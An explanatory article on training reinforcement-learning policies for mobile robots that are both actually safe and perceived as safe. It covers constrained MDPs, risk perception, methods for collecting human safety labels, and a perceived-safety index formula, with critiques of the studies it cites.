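# Training reinforcement-learning policies to be safe and to be perceived as safe

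## Actual safety and perceived safety

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers use the method for robots and automated vehicles that move among people, which raises the questions of how often the trained machine hurts someone and how safe people nearby think it is. Actual and perceived safety can differ. A hospital robot that has never hurt anyone may still make nurses flatten themselves against the wall, while another that nobody minds may have a sensor that misses people on crutches.

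### A delivery robot in a corridor

A wheeled robot that carries parcels along an office corridor has to pass people on the way. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) sets out the usual vocabulary for such a case. At each time step, the agent, here the robot's control program, receives the *state*, which includes the robot's position and speed, the walls, the people in view and where they are heading. The agent then selects an *action*, such as braking or steering slightly left. The state changes, partly because of the action and partly because people move on their own, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule the designer wrote beforehand. The rule might give the robot 10 points for a delivery and subtract 1 point for every second it takes.

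The *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights until the total reward stops rising. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the policy, for example from the mail room to an office door. A researcher can add up the reward along a rollout, and also show the recording to somebody and ask whether the robot's behaviour looked safe.

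Reinforcement learning suits tasks where the designer can state the goal but not how to reach it. For example, it is easy to specify "arrive quickly" but hard to specify how to get past two people carrying a table, so the designer hopes the agent will learn this by trial and error. Trial and error is itself hazardous around people, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez treat exploration and safety as conflicting aims. They also sort existing definitions of "safe" reinforcement learning into four groups, none of which concerns how safe people feel: steady performance under varied conditions, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for people to intervene.

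### Why designers charge for danger separately

Penalizing collisions is the obvious way to make the robot careful, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several reasons an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide. Taking the risk may earn more reward, the designer may have set the penalty on the wrong scale, or the agent's estimates of future reward may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

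A small reward for speed can outweigh the penalty for collisions. Suppose that the corridor robot saves three seconds, worth 3 points, by squeezing past a person, and that this leads to a collision one time in a hundred. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, the expected penalty is 1 point, so squeezing past gains 2 points on average and training will favour it. A penalty of 1,000 points would reverse the result, but the designer would have to know the chance of a collision to choose that figure, and would have to choose again whenever the reward for speed changed.

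For this reason designers often keep a safety cost, a separate number that the agent runs up in unsafe states or by unsafe actions, and set a limit on it. The resulting problem has the name *constrained Markov decision process*. In words: among all policies whose expected total cost stays at or below a limit d, find the one with the highest expected total reward. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

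$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here τ is a rollout of the policy π, r is the reward at each step, c is the cost at each step, and 𝔼 is the average over many rollouts. Many versions also give later steps less weight. Suppose the corridor robot incurs a cost of 1 per collision and meets one person per delivery, and the limit d is 0.001, or one collision per thousand deliveries. Squeezing past every time has an expected cost of 0.01, ten times the limit, so the constraint rules it out however much time it saves.

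However, training for reward tends to push the expected cost up to the limit. If a wide pass never ends in a collision, the best policy under these numbers squeezes past on one delivery in ten, which brings the expected cost to 0.001. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a lower d or another kind of constraint. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe several, including a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold and a condition that must hold at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows for several costs, each with its own limit, so contact and near misses could be limited separately.

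*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both averages under the true dynamics, the way the world actually responds to the robot, which the agent does not know. A policy that meets its limit in a simulator where pedestrians are polite may therefore exceed it in a real corridor. The guarantee also covers only what the designer included in the cost c. If c counts only contact, the robot can frighten someone by passing them without adding to the cost.

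### Three kinds of safety

Linard's lecture slides from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish three kinds of safety. *Actual safety*, which Linard calls objective safety, is what happens in use, measured for example by counting accidents with and without a new sensor. *Normative safety* is compliance with standards and good practice. Fitting the sensor is normative safety because it is an engineer's attempt to reduce risk, but engineers can tell whether it worked only by measuring actual and perceived safety. *Perceived safety* is how people judge or feel the risk. Highway engineers make nearly the same distinctions. Roundabouts make many drivers nervous despite a good accident record, while traffic lights feel safe but can increase crashes at some junctions.

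The EU's machinery rules, published on EUR-Lex, show what a norm for the corridor robot might look like. They require an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed and guarded zone, to carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or to do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A robot with such a device can meet this requirement and still run into people. The rules also cover a small part of perceived safety. Interacting with a machine may cause "psychological stress", and designers must adapt how they prevent it to the way people and the machine share a space.

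Actual safety is a fact about the policy, but people can only estimate it. *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (2013) quotes a 1992 report from Britain's Royal Society, which said that separating "objective" from perceived risk was no longer a mainstream position. The paper treats this as an overstatement and points out that Britain's Department of Transport kept the two firmly apart. But it also describes the official figure as an estimate and notes that authorities sometimes cannot agree on what to measure. This matters for robots because their accident records are short. A thousand deliveries without a collision are statistically compatible with a true rate of about three collisions per thousand deliveries.

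Perceived safety is hard to separate from related concepts. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021), a survey, lists psychological safety, trust, comfort, stress, fear and anxiety among the terms researchers use for related ideas. One common definition, which *Safe Spot* (2024) adopts for a study of four-legged robots, combines the perceived level of danger with the level of comfort. Keeping the two separate is more useful. Perceived safety is about whether the system's behaviour seems likely to hurt a person, and comfort is about how pleasant the person finds the encounter. Linard describes trust as confidence that the system will help a person reach a goal.

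*Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2022) shows that perceived safety is closely related to comfort, sense of control and trust, but distinct from them. Twenty-seven young adults played a quiz game with a robot that behaved normally in one round and badly in four others, in a different way each time. Across rounds, perceived safety correlated with comfort at 0.78, with sense of control at 0.72 and with trust at 0.67. When the robot reacted to the players with displeasure, comfort fell clearly, from 5.02 to 3.99, but perceived safety fell only from 3.70 to 3.34, which was not a reliable difference. Perceived safety fell by nearly the same amount when the players lost control (to 2.97) as when the robot failed at its job (to 2.90). Trust, however, fell from 86 to 68 when the players lost control and to 43 when the robot failed. A person can therefore doubt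 that a robot will do its job without feeling any more threatened by it. The players were seated at a quiz and unlikely to be hit by anything, so the size of these gaps when people meet a robot in a corridor is unknown.

Understanding a robot does not guarantee feeling safe near it. The review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a collaborative task with a robot called HERB, motion designed to reveal the robot's goal cut the time people needed to infer it by 33% but did not improve perceived safety. Akalin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lichtenthäler and others that found the opposite for a robot crossing a person's path. The difference in tasks may fully explain the conflicting results.

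### How the two can come apart

The corridor robot can be safe or dangerous, and people can perceive it as either, which gives four cases. If it is safe and people think so, they simply walk past it. If it is dangerous and looks it, cutting corners at speed, it may well injure someone. But frightened people jump aside, keep out of the corridor and complain until the building manager switches it off, which partly makes up for the designer's failure to make it safe.

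It is worse when a dangerous robot seems harmless. For example, a slow robot with a friendly light on top might have a scanner that misses anyone crouching to tie a shoe. People may stop watching it, leave bags in its way and let children run ahead because they assume it will stop. The robot can already injure people, and this misplaced reliance, which Linard calls *overtrust*, makes injury more likely. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) cites evidence from driver training that crash rates go up after new drivers learn to handle skids, perhaps because the course makes them feel safer and they then take more risks. If that conjecture is right, a gain in perceived safety caused a loss of actual safety.

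The remaining case is a safe robot that frightens people. It might pass 30 centimetres from someone's shoulder at a brisk walking pace, with brakes and sensors good enough that it never touches anyone. Staff might still wait in doorways until it has gone, or take the stairs. Akalin and colleagues cite work by Lasota and Shah showing that a robot that only prevents collisions can still leave people feeling less safe. According to *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), drivers of automated cars who misjudge the risk may distrust the system and intervene unnecessarily. Avoidance can also expose people to greater danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although flying was safer. A designer who tries to reassure everyone by making the robot very slow may delay deliveries without making anyone less likely to get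 hurt.

A training method that uses only people's ratings cannot distinguish a friendly robot with a bad scanner from one that is actually safe, because people rate both highly.

### Why people and statistics disagree about risk

In *Rating the Risks*, a classic study from the 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether lay judgements of risk are accident statistics with some random error added. Experts and three groups of lay people rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power, and the researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of them. The experts' average ratings followed the deaths so closely that the researchers concluded experts took "risk" to mean yearly deaths. Lay ratings followed the deaths only moderately.

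Part of the gap came from disagreement about facts. Nearly 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, while the official safety study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. But lay people also seemed to mean something more by "risk", as their risk ratings rose with how much they dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought a mishap was to kill. Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgements of two of the lay groups almost perfectly. Respondents also rated the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and unfamiliar.

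All three apply to a passer-by who meets a delivery robot, since she did not ask for it, cannot steer it and may never have seen one before. The study covered whole technologies rather than two seconds of a robot's motion, so applying its findings here is a guess. If they do apply, people who rate a robot "unsafe" may be objecting to having no say as well as estimating harm.

### Two reasons to train on people's judgements

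One reason to still use people's judgements of safety in training is that fear and stress are bad for a person even if the robot never touches her. Unease is also a barrier to use. Akalin and colleagues report a study by Xu and others in which perceived safety directly predicted whether people accepted automated vehicles.

The other reason is that people may notice danger that the designer missed. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* describes the connection between actual and perceived risk as strong, though the exact mapping from one to the other remains unclear. Evidence on that mapping is thin, partly because, as *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes, researchers have mostly studied actual and perceived safety separately. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)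 offers an encouraging sign. It compared feedback that a robot's co-workers volunteered with feedback that the system requested. The volunteered feedback was sparser but appeared more sensitive to violations of physical safety.

The same label should be treated differently depending on which of these reasons lies behind it. Suppose an office worker watches a rollout and marks it unsafe as the robot passes a closed door. If she did so because the robot came too near for her liking, she is the authority, since nobody can correct her about her own fear. Her fear still matters even if ten colleagues feel fine. The designer can weigh her comfort against delivery time, adapt the robot to her, and let it pass closer once she is used to it. The designer also wants to know how people differ. In the quiz experiment, men gave the same robot higher average ratings of perceived safety than women did (3.67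 against 3.06).

The worker may instead know that the door opens outwards and that people come through it without looking. In that case, her label is evidence about a hazard rather than about her own feelings, and it can be mistaken. Asking more raters would help check it, as would counting how often the door opens as the robot passes. If she is right, the remedy belongs in the safety cost or in a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and it should stay there even after everyone in the office has stopped worrying. In *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Marta (2025) argues that a single reward cannot capture most human goals. The worker's label illustrates this, because one number would have to represent both her fear and her knowledge of the door.

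The difference is clearest when she gives a label of "safe". The label is good evidence that she is at ease, which is a reason to let the robot pass a little closer if the distance was only for her comfort. But it tells us little about a scanner she cannot see, and it is not a reason to raise d.

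## Asking people how safe a robot's behaviour feels

A designer could get the office worker's label by giving her a questionnaire at the end of the week, a button to press as the robot goes by, or two recordings to choose between. He could also tape sensors to her skin or measure how far she steps aside. These methods can produce different labels for the same robot, and a policy trained on one of them will not reflect whatever that method misses. Little research exists to guide the choice. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, note that empirical studies of how safe pedestrians feel around mobile robots are rare.

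### Questionnaires, buttons and comparisons

Researchers usually give people a questionnaire after the event, sometimes with only one question. The review *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* describes an experiment in which people rated their comfort from 1 to 5 while the researchers varied the robot's speed, distance and manner of approach. Several standard questionnaires appear in *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction*. The Godspeed questionnaire, for example, has a scale for perceived safety, while the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale measures what someone thinks of robots in general. Linard recommends a validated questionnaire over a homemade one, but a questionnaire validated in one setting may not be valid in another. The Car Technology Acceptance Model, which has items on perceived safety, is based on a small sample from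 the United States and takes the driver's point of view, so it may be a poor fit for pedestrians.

Most questions about perceived safety also come inside questionnaires about trust, according to the systematic review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*. In the quiz experiment by Akalin and colleagues, when a robot failed at its job, people's trust in it fell far more than their perceived safety. A score that combines the two could therefore make a robot that does its job badly look like one that feels unsafe.

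A questionnaire also usually gives only one score for a whole session. If the corridor robot passes someone twenty times and frightens her once, a score of 5 out of 7 does not show which pass frightened her, and the learning algorithm needs this information to change the right action. Asking after every pass would help, but Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, point out that repeating the same questions introduces memory effects. They also note that people tend to choose the middle of a scale.

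A rating given during the encounter, such as a press of a thumbs-down button, applies to a particular moment but carries little information. The rater usually has other work to do and may press late or not at all, so the designer cannot tell whether a missing rating means she was content or busy.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater watches two rollouts and picks the one that seems safer. A standard way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each rollout a score u and assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is

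$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and it predicts the same if the scores are −5 and −6. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish two pleasant passes from two terrifying ones. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to studies that have people compare two robot paths without asking whether either is acceptable. This is a serious problem for a safety constraint, because a cost limit needs a zero point. A designer can supply one by also having raters judge some rollouts one at a time.

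### Signals from the body

Sensors record continuously and the wearer does not have to answer anything. The two most common signals are the heartbeat and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Stress tends to make the heart beat faster and more regularly. One measure of regularity, RMSSD, is the root mean square of the changes from one gap between beats to the next:

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(g_{i+1} - g_i)^2}$$

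Here g is the length of a gap and N is the number of gaps. Gaps of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds give an RMSSD of 55 milliseconds, while gaps of 700, 705 and 698 milliseconds give 6. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) studies a humanoid robot that guides older people as they walk, and treats a lower RMSSD as a sign of stress.

Skin conductance has a slowly changing level and short spikes that follow moments of arousal. Researchers can use the spikes to distinguish reactions that a questionnaire would merge. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), which studied wearable robotic arms, used skin responses to detect quick reactions as an arm entered the space near the body, and questionnaires to collect the wearer's considered judgement after the task.

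Gupta and Shin's team tested both signals on people who were only sharing a room with robots. Seventeen people from the University of Texas at Austin sat in an apartment while one or two robot dogs, a Boston Dynamics Spot and a Unitree Go1, moved around. Each participant wore a thin heart sensor on the chest and a wristwatch that measured skin conductance. Over eight trials, the researchers varied the number of robots, whether the robots were travelling through the apartment or searching it, and whether participants sat together or apart. Participants also watched a five-minute nature video before and after the trials to provide a relaxed baseline.

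On average, the signals indicated more stress with robots present than during the video, more with two robots than with one, and more when the robots were travelling than when they were searching. Sitting together or apart made no clear difference. The researchers then trained a classifier on the signals, testing it each time on a person whose data had been left out of the training. It correctly identified 82.5% of the trials with robots and 70% of the baseline recordings. When the options were no robot, one robot or two, it was right on only 46.7% of the one-robot trials and 56.7% of the two-robot trials, compared with about a third for guessing. The signals were a fair guide to whether a robot was there but a weaker guide to what it was doing, which is the information a training method most needs.

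It is also unclear what the signals measured. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* treats a faster heartbeat as a sign of "higher stress, anger, anxiety and/or fear". Interest in a robot dog might also raise arousal, especially compared with a video meant to relax people. A poster about the Texas experiments, *A Pilot Study on Human Reactions to Robot Dogs*, describes participants as more "nervous" in the conditions where the paper on those experiments calls them more stressed. Skin conductance values also depend on the choice of baseline, so the walking-guidance study used two. Even with seated participants, Gupta and colleagues had to filter noise out of some skin recordings, which may have come from electrodes losing contact when people moved. Recordings from someone walking down a corridor would probably be noisier.

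The signals also don't show why someone is tense. A sensor might show that somebody's pulse changed as Spot came in, but the person would have to explain that the robot was blocking the door. Gupta and colleagues suggest that searching robots caused less stress because they stayed near people for longer and became familiar, but acknowledge that testing this would require analysing distances, interviews and questionnaires. The data for this exist in their dataset, *Community Embedded Robotics* (2024), which covers 24 people and includes a questionnaire after each trial and focus groups at the end, with counts of how often participants mentioned each factor that influences perceived safety.

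### When people say one thing and do another

Designers can also observe people's behaviour, such as the distance they keep from a robot. This distance is a popular measure, partly because it converts easily into a rule, which Linard gives in the lecture slides: the robot should keep the same distance from people as they keep from it. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026) had people do a simulated loading task near a robot while varying its speed, its path and the height of its shelf. They examined both how safe people felt and the distances they kept, and found that the robot's speed and path had the largest effects overall.

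However, Linard notes that the distance people keep from a robot depends on whether it looks like a person, an animal or a machine, on the task, and on whether the robot is physically present. A distance measured with one robot may therefore be wrong for another. The building also matters, because a frightened person cannot step two metres aside in a narrow corridor, while someone in a wide one may give the robot plenty of room out of politeness. Other behavioural measures include how often people intervene when a robot makes a risky decision. Linard and colleagues have also used a game of chicken, in which two parties head towards each other until one swerves, to study when a robot should give way.

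What people say about a robot does not always match how they behave around it. Linard warns that somebody may claim to trust a system completely and still not rely on it. One reason is that a questionnaire records an impression people have had time to think about, while stepping back from a robot is quick and may be involuntary. Psychologists call the first kind of measure *explicit* and the second *implicit*. Some implicit measures do not need the robot to be present, such as how fast someone clicks on the word "safe" after seeing its picture.

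What people say and how they move may also concern different things. "I feel safe around this robot" is a judgement about the robot in general, but a step backwards is a reaction to one pass, perhaps one where the robot turned late. Calling a robot safe also takes no effort, while avoiding it may mean a long detour, so a worker who dislikes the robot may still use its corridor every day. Training a policy on the distance people keep from the robot would then treat her as content.

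Even interviews and surveys, which both record stated opinions, can conflict. *What's That Robot Doing Here?* examined whether a visible sign of human control, such as a leash, changed how people saw a robot dog they happened to meet. Interviews with 21 people suggested that another person's presence made reactions more positive, but the survey results did not match. Standard surveys may be a poor fit for chance encounters, since many were written for people who use or talk to the robot. Averaging conflicting measures would hide the disagreement, so it is better to find out what each person was responding to.

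### Feedback on request and feedback by choice

Researchers who train robots on human feedback have rarely measured whether people feel safe with the trained robot. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Coroiu and colleagues at the German research institute DLR, searched for studies from 2020 to 2025 that trained a robot this way and measured effects on both the robot and the people. Of 199 records, 20 qualified. One measured perceived safety, one trust, five satisfaction and five cognitive load. Eight counted how much feedback people gave. Half of the 20 had fewer than 25 participants.

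The search covered one database and left out studies of only the robot or only the person, so these figures understate the amount of work. The 20 also include a study that trained a shield on ratings of perceived safety, so the count of one seems to refer to studies that measured perceived safety as an outcome.

Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment on the timing of feedback. Participants stood in a virtual workshop and sorted crates by the colour of the objects inside. A humanoid robot brought the crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants could rate the humanoid by answering "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group of 23 opened the rating window whenever they liked, while the other 21 participants got a prompt after every third crate that reached the belt. After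 at most 15 minutes, everyone filled in questionnaires on perceived safety, sense of control and mental workload.

| | Feedback by choice | Feedback on request |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Share of positive responses | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Slope for perceived safety | about 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Slope for physical threat | about 0.05 | −0.11 |

Prompting produced more answers without a clear increase in workload or in the time each answer took, but nearly all the answers were approvals. On average, prompted participants complained about 0.6 times each, while participants who chose when to answer complained about 1.2 times each. A policy needs complaints to learn which behaviour to avoid, so the smaller set of answers may be more useful.

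The third row of the table comes from a statistical model that relates a person's thumbs-ups to her score on the perceived-safety questionnaire. With p as the probability of a thumbs-up, S as that score and C as her sense of control, the model for group g is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_g + b_g S + k_g C$$

The slope b shows how closely the button presses follow the questionnaire. It was 1.0 higher in the group that chose when to respond, and under the model the true difference has a 95% probability of lying between 0.13 and 1.9 (the 95% credible interval). One extra unit of perceived safety nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs-up in that group but barely changed them in the prompted group. The interval is wide, and a difference near its lower end would hardly matter in practice.

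Each participant had only one questionnaire score, so this result only compares participants with one another. Those who felt less safe overall complained more often when they could choose the moment. The experiment does not show that they complained at the moments when they felt unsafe, although a learning algorithm would depend on this.

The researchers used *inverse time to collision* to test whether feedback also varied with physical danger. This is the speed at which two bodies are approaching each other divided by the distance between them, so a higher value means less time to react. A robot 3 metres away and approaching at 1.5 metres per second would arrive in 2 seconds, which gives an inverse time to collision of 0.5 per second. At 1 metre and the same speed, it is 1.5 per second. For each response, the researchers took the highest value in the five seconds before the rating window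 opened.

Here the slopes of the two groups differed by 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35, which just includes zero. The estimates do not support Coroiu and colleagues' reading of this difference as a sign that freely given feedback is more sensitive to safety violations. In the prompted group the slope was −0.11, so approval became slightly less likely as the threat rose, as expected, although this interval also includes zero. Adding 0.16 gives a slope of about 0.05 for the group that chose when to respond, so their approval became slightly *more* likely as the threat rose. The study is therefore evidence that people who choose when to respond reveal more about how safe they feel, but not that they are better at detecting danger.

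The set-up made danger hard to detect. The robot stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so it never hit anybody, and participants could reasonably call the distance sufficient even if they disliked it. The question was about distance to all the "actors", including robots, and did not mention feelings. The prompts appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have made participants more approving.

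The participants were a convenience sample from the two sites of the institute, which specialises in AI safety. The researchers excluded four of the 48 people who finished because they gave no feedback. If these four were mostly in the group that was free to stay silent, the analysis left out that group's quietest members. The reported numbers also contain an error, because an average count cannot be 9.22 over 21 people or 5.24 over 23. Both averages are possible if the group sizes are swapped.

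The biggest gap is that nobody trained a policy on the answers. Feedback by choice might produce a robot that feels safer, or the smaller number of responses might give the algorithm too little to learn from.

### Where the rater stands

Developers often judge a robot's path from above, on a screen. Agrawal and Akhtar's team tested whether people judge the path the same way when they meet the robot. In virtual reality, two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a Toyota service robot drove between them. Twenty-four participants, 27 years old on average, saw the scene from overhead and from the viewpoints of the pedestrians nearest to and farthest from the robot. The robot passed 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and about 2.5 metres from the farthest.

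The robot followed a path from a classical planning method, followed a path from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or followed the learned path and also nodded at the viewer. Every participant saw all nine combinations, in varied order. After each one, they used seven-point scales to rate the robot's sociability (how warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly it seemed) and its disturbance (how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird it seemed). The table gives the mean sociability rating, followed by the mean disturbance rating.

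| Viewpoint | Classical path | Learned path | Learned path with nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 3.90 / 2.39 | 3.99 / 2.31 | 3.99 / 2.07 |
| Farthest pedestrian | 3.96 / 2.29 | 4.00 / 1.92 | 4.71 / 2.47 |
| Nearest pedestrian | 3.15 / 2.80 | 3.50 / 2.51 | 4.48 / 2.91 |

Across the three versions, disturbance ratings averaged 2.26 from the overhead view and 2.74 from the nearest pedestrian's view. The difference of about half a point is statistically significant, though both averages are low on the scale. From the farthest pedestrian's view, the average was 2.23, practically the same as from overhead. Being close to the robot evidently raised disturbance, since the first-person view alone made no difference.

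Sociability ratings varied less with viewpoint. They were lower from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint than from the farthest's, but neither differed reliably from the overhead ratings. A developer who collected only overhead sociability ratings would have seen a score near the middle of the scale and no sign that the robot bothered the person beside it.

When the robot nodded, its sociability rating for the nearest pedestrian rose from 3.50 to 4.48. Its disturbance rating rose from 2.51 to 2.91, a change well within chance. The robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gesture from that of the slowing. If the gesture was responsible, a policy trained to raise sociability ratings could learn to nod and keep passing people at 0.95 metres. People would like the robot more, but they would be just as uneasy and just as likely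 to be hit.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that disturbance depends mainly on passing distance, whereas sociability also depends on how early the robot changes lane. The nearest pedestrian found the learned path, which moved over sooner, more sociable than the classical one. But the study did not test distance on its own, because the robot passed at the same distance on both paths, and the near and far pedestrians also walked in different places. A proper test would compare several passing distances with the pedestrian in the same position. Virtual reality also removes the robot's noise and any real chance of contact. The researchers accepted this to isolate the effect of viewpoint, and expect that a physical robot might provoke stronger reactions.

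### Writing a feedback protocol

Before collecting labels for the corridor robot, a designer has to decide who will judge it. The people who meet it are the obvious choice, but their attitudes to robots differ and can affect their ratings. In the viewpoint study, participants who disliked the idea of interacting with robots gave lower sociability ratings. This attitude accounted for 39% of the variation between people in sociability ratings, but almost none of the variation in disturbance ratings. Both figures are rough because the study had only 24 participants, but they are a reason to store each label with its rater and to ask raters about their attitudes beforehand. Otherwise, a policy may seem to get friendlier only because raters who dislike robots have dropped out.

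Researchers should also record the rater's position and the distance at which the robot passed. If people judge recordings, the camera should be at the eye level of the nearest pedestrian, because the designer wants to predict that pedestrian's unease. Someone watching overhead footage may have a poor sense of how the pass felt but can still be a good judge of whether it was dangerous, because the footage may show hazards the pedestrian cannot see, such as a child behind a corner.

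Designers could combine a button that people can press at any moment with occasional prompts after randomly chosen passes. The prompts would give designers some idea of what it means when people don't press the button, and choosing the passes at random would keep the prompts from always coming at the end of a successful delivery. Since people react late, the system should save the robot's movements for several seconds before each press. A questionnaire at the end of the day can show whether the presses match the person's overall impression.

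The wording of a question determines how the answer can be used. "Did the robot keep sufficient distance?" could be about a rule, a risk of injury or a feeling, and the designer cannot tell which the rater had in mind. It would be clearer to ask the rater how safe she felt and, separately, whether she noticed anything that could have hurt someone and what it was. Her first answer can be used directly in training as a measure of perceived safety, but an engineer needs to check the second.

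## Writing perceived safety as a formula

People can rate a few hundred of the corridor robot's passes, but it will make many thousands more in training, mostly in a simulator where nobody can rate them. The designer therefore needs a function that uses measurements such as distance and speed to estimate how safe a pass would seem. Researchers have tried short formulas with a setting for each person, rules written in temporal logic, and models learned from ratings or videos. Anything the function leaves out cannot affect training. For example, if distance is its only input, a quiet robot and a screeching one get the same score at the same distance.

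### A safety index with a personal exponent

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, describe a *generalized safety index* for mobile robots, which runs from 0 (risky) to 1 (probably safe). It depends on the distance d between the robot and a person, the speed v at which that distance is shrinking, and the robot's strongest braking, A_max. The calculation has two steps:

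$$b = \frac{d - D_{\min} - s(v)\,\dfrac{v^2}{2A_{\max}}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}, \qquad \text{index} = \big[\min(\max(b, 0), 1)\big]^{\rho}$$

The term v²/2A_max is the robot's stopping distance. The sign s(v) is +1 when the robot approaches and −1 when it moves away, so a receding robot scores higher than an approaching one. D_min is the smallest acceptable gap, D_max is a distance that counts as fully safe, and the exponent ρ (rho) is the personal setting.

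The limits D_min and D_max come from proxemics, the study of the space people keep around themselves. It divides that space into an intimate zone up to 0.46 metres from the body, a personal zone up to 1.2 metres, a social zone up to 3.7 metres, and a public zone beyond that. Pandey and colleagues suggest 0.46 metres for D_min and 3.7 metres for D_max. These are starting values at best, since the distance people keep from a robot varies with its appearance and its task.

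Suppose the corridor robot is 2 metres from someone, approaching at 0.75 metres per second, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.75²/2, or about 0.28 metres, to stop. Subtracting this and the minimum gap from the 2 metres leaves 1.26 metres, and dividing by 3.24 (the difference between the limits) gives b = 0.39. The index is also 0.39 for a person with ρ = 1, but it is 0.39², or 0.15, for ρ = 2 and the square root of 0.39, or 0.62, for ρ = 0.5. The table gives the index at other distances for the same speed and braking.

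| Distance | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 m | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 3 m | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 4 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exponent changes the shape of the curve but not its endpoints. At this speed, the index reaches zero at 0.74 metres for everybody, so a robot that stops only at zero would treat a nervous person and a relaxed one alike. The exponent matters when the designer sets a threshold between the endpoints. If the robot must slow down whenever the index falls below 0.3, it will slow down at 2.5 metres from a person with ρ = 2, at 1.7 metres for ρ = 1 and at 1 metre for ρ = 0.5.

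The formula printed by Pandey and colleagues takes the power before clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. This causes errors at close range, where b is negative. With ρ = 2, squaring makes b positive, so a robot approaching at 0.75 metres per second would score 0.05 when already touching someone, the same as at 1.5 metres. With ρ = 0.5, the formula would require the square root of a negative number. Clipping b at zero before taking the power, as above, avoids both problems.

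The index has another weakness when robots pass people instead of driving towards them. When the robot is level with someone's shoulder, the distance between them momentarily stops changing, so v is zero however fast the robot is going. A robot 1 metre away then gets the same score at any speed. The index is therefore better suited to head-on approaches than to the corridor robot's usual work.

### Fitting the exponent to one person

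Pandey and colleagues find each person's ρ by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the value that makes the person's actual ratings most probable. They assume that each rating y equals the index plus a random error from a normal distribution. For n ratings, the logarithm of the likelihood is then, apart from a constant,

$$\ell(\rho) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \text{index}_i(\rho)\big)^2$$

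where σ is the typical size of an error. Because of the minus sign, the likelihood is highest when the squared differences between ratings and index add up to the least. The method is therefore the same as least squares, the usual way of fitting a curve to points.

For example, suppose someone rates two approaches, with b = 0.39 and b = 0.70, at 0.60 and 0.85 on the scale of the index. The squared differences between her ratings and the index add up to 0.33 with ρ = 2, 0.067 with ρ = 1 and 0.001 with ρ = 0.5, so 0.5 fits her best of the three. She rates the robot as safer than its distance and speed alone would suggest.

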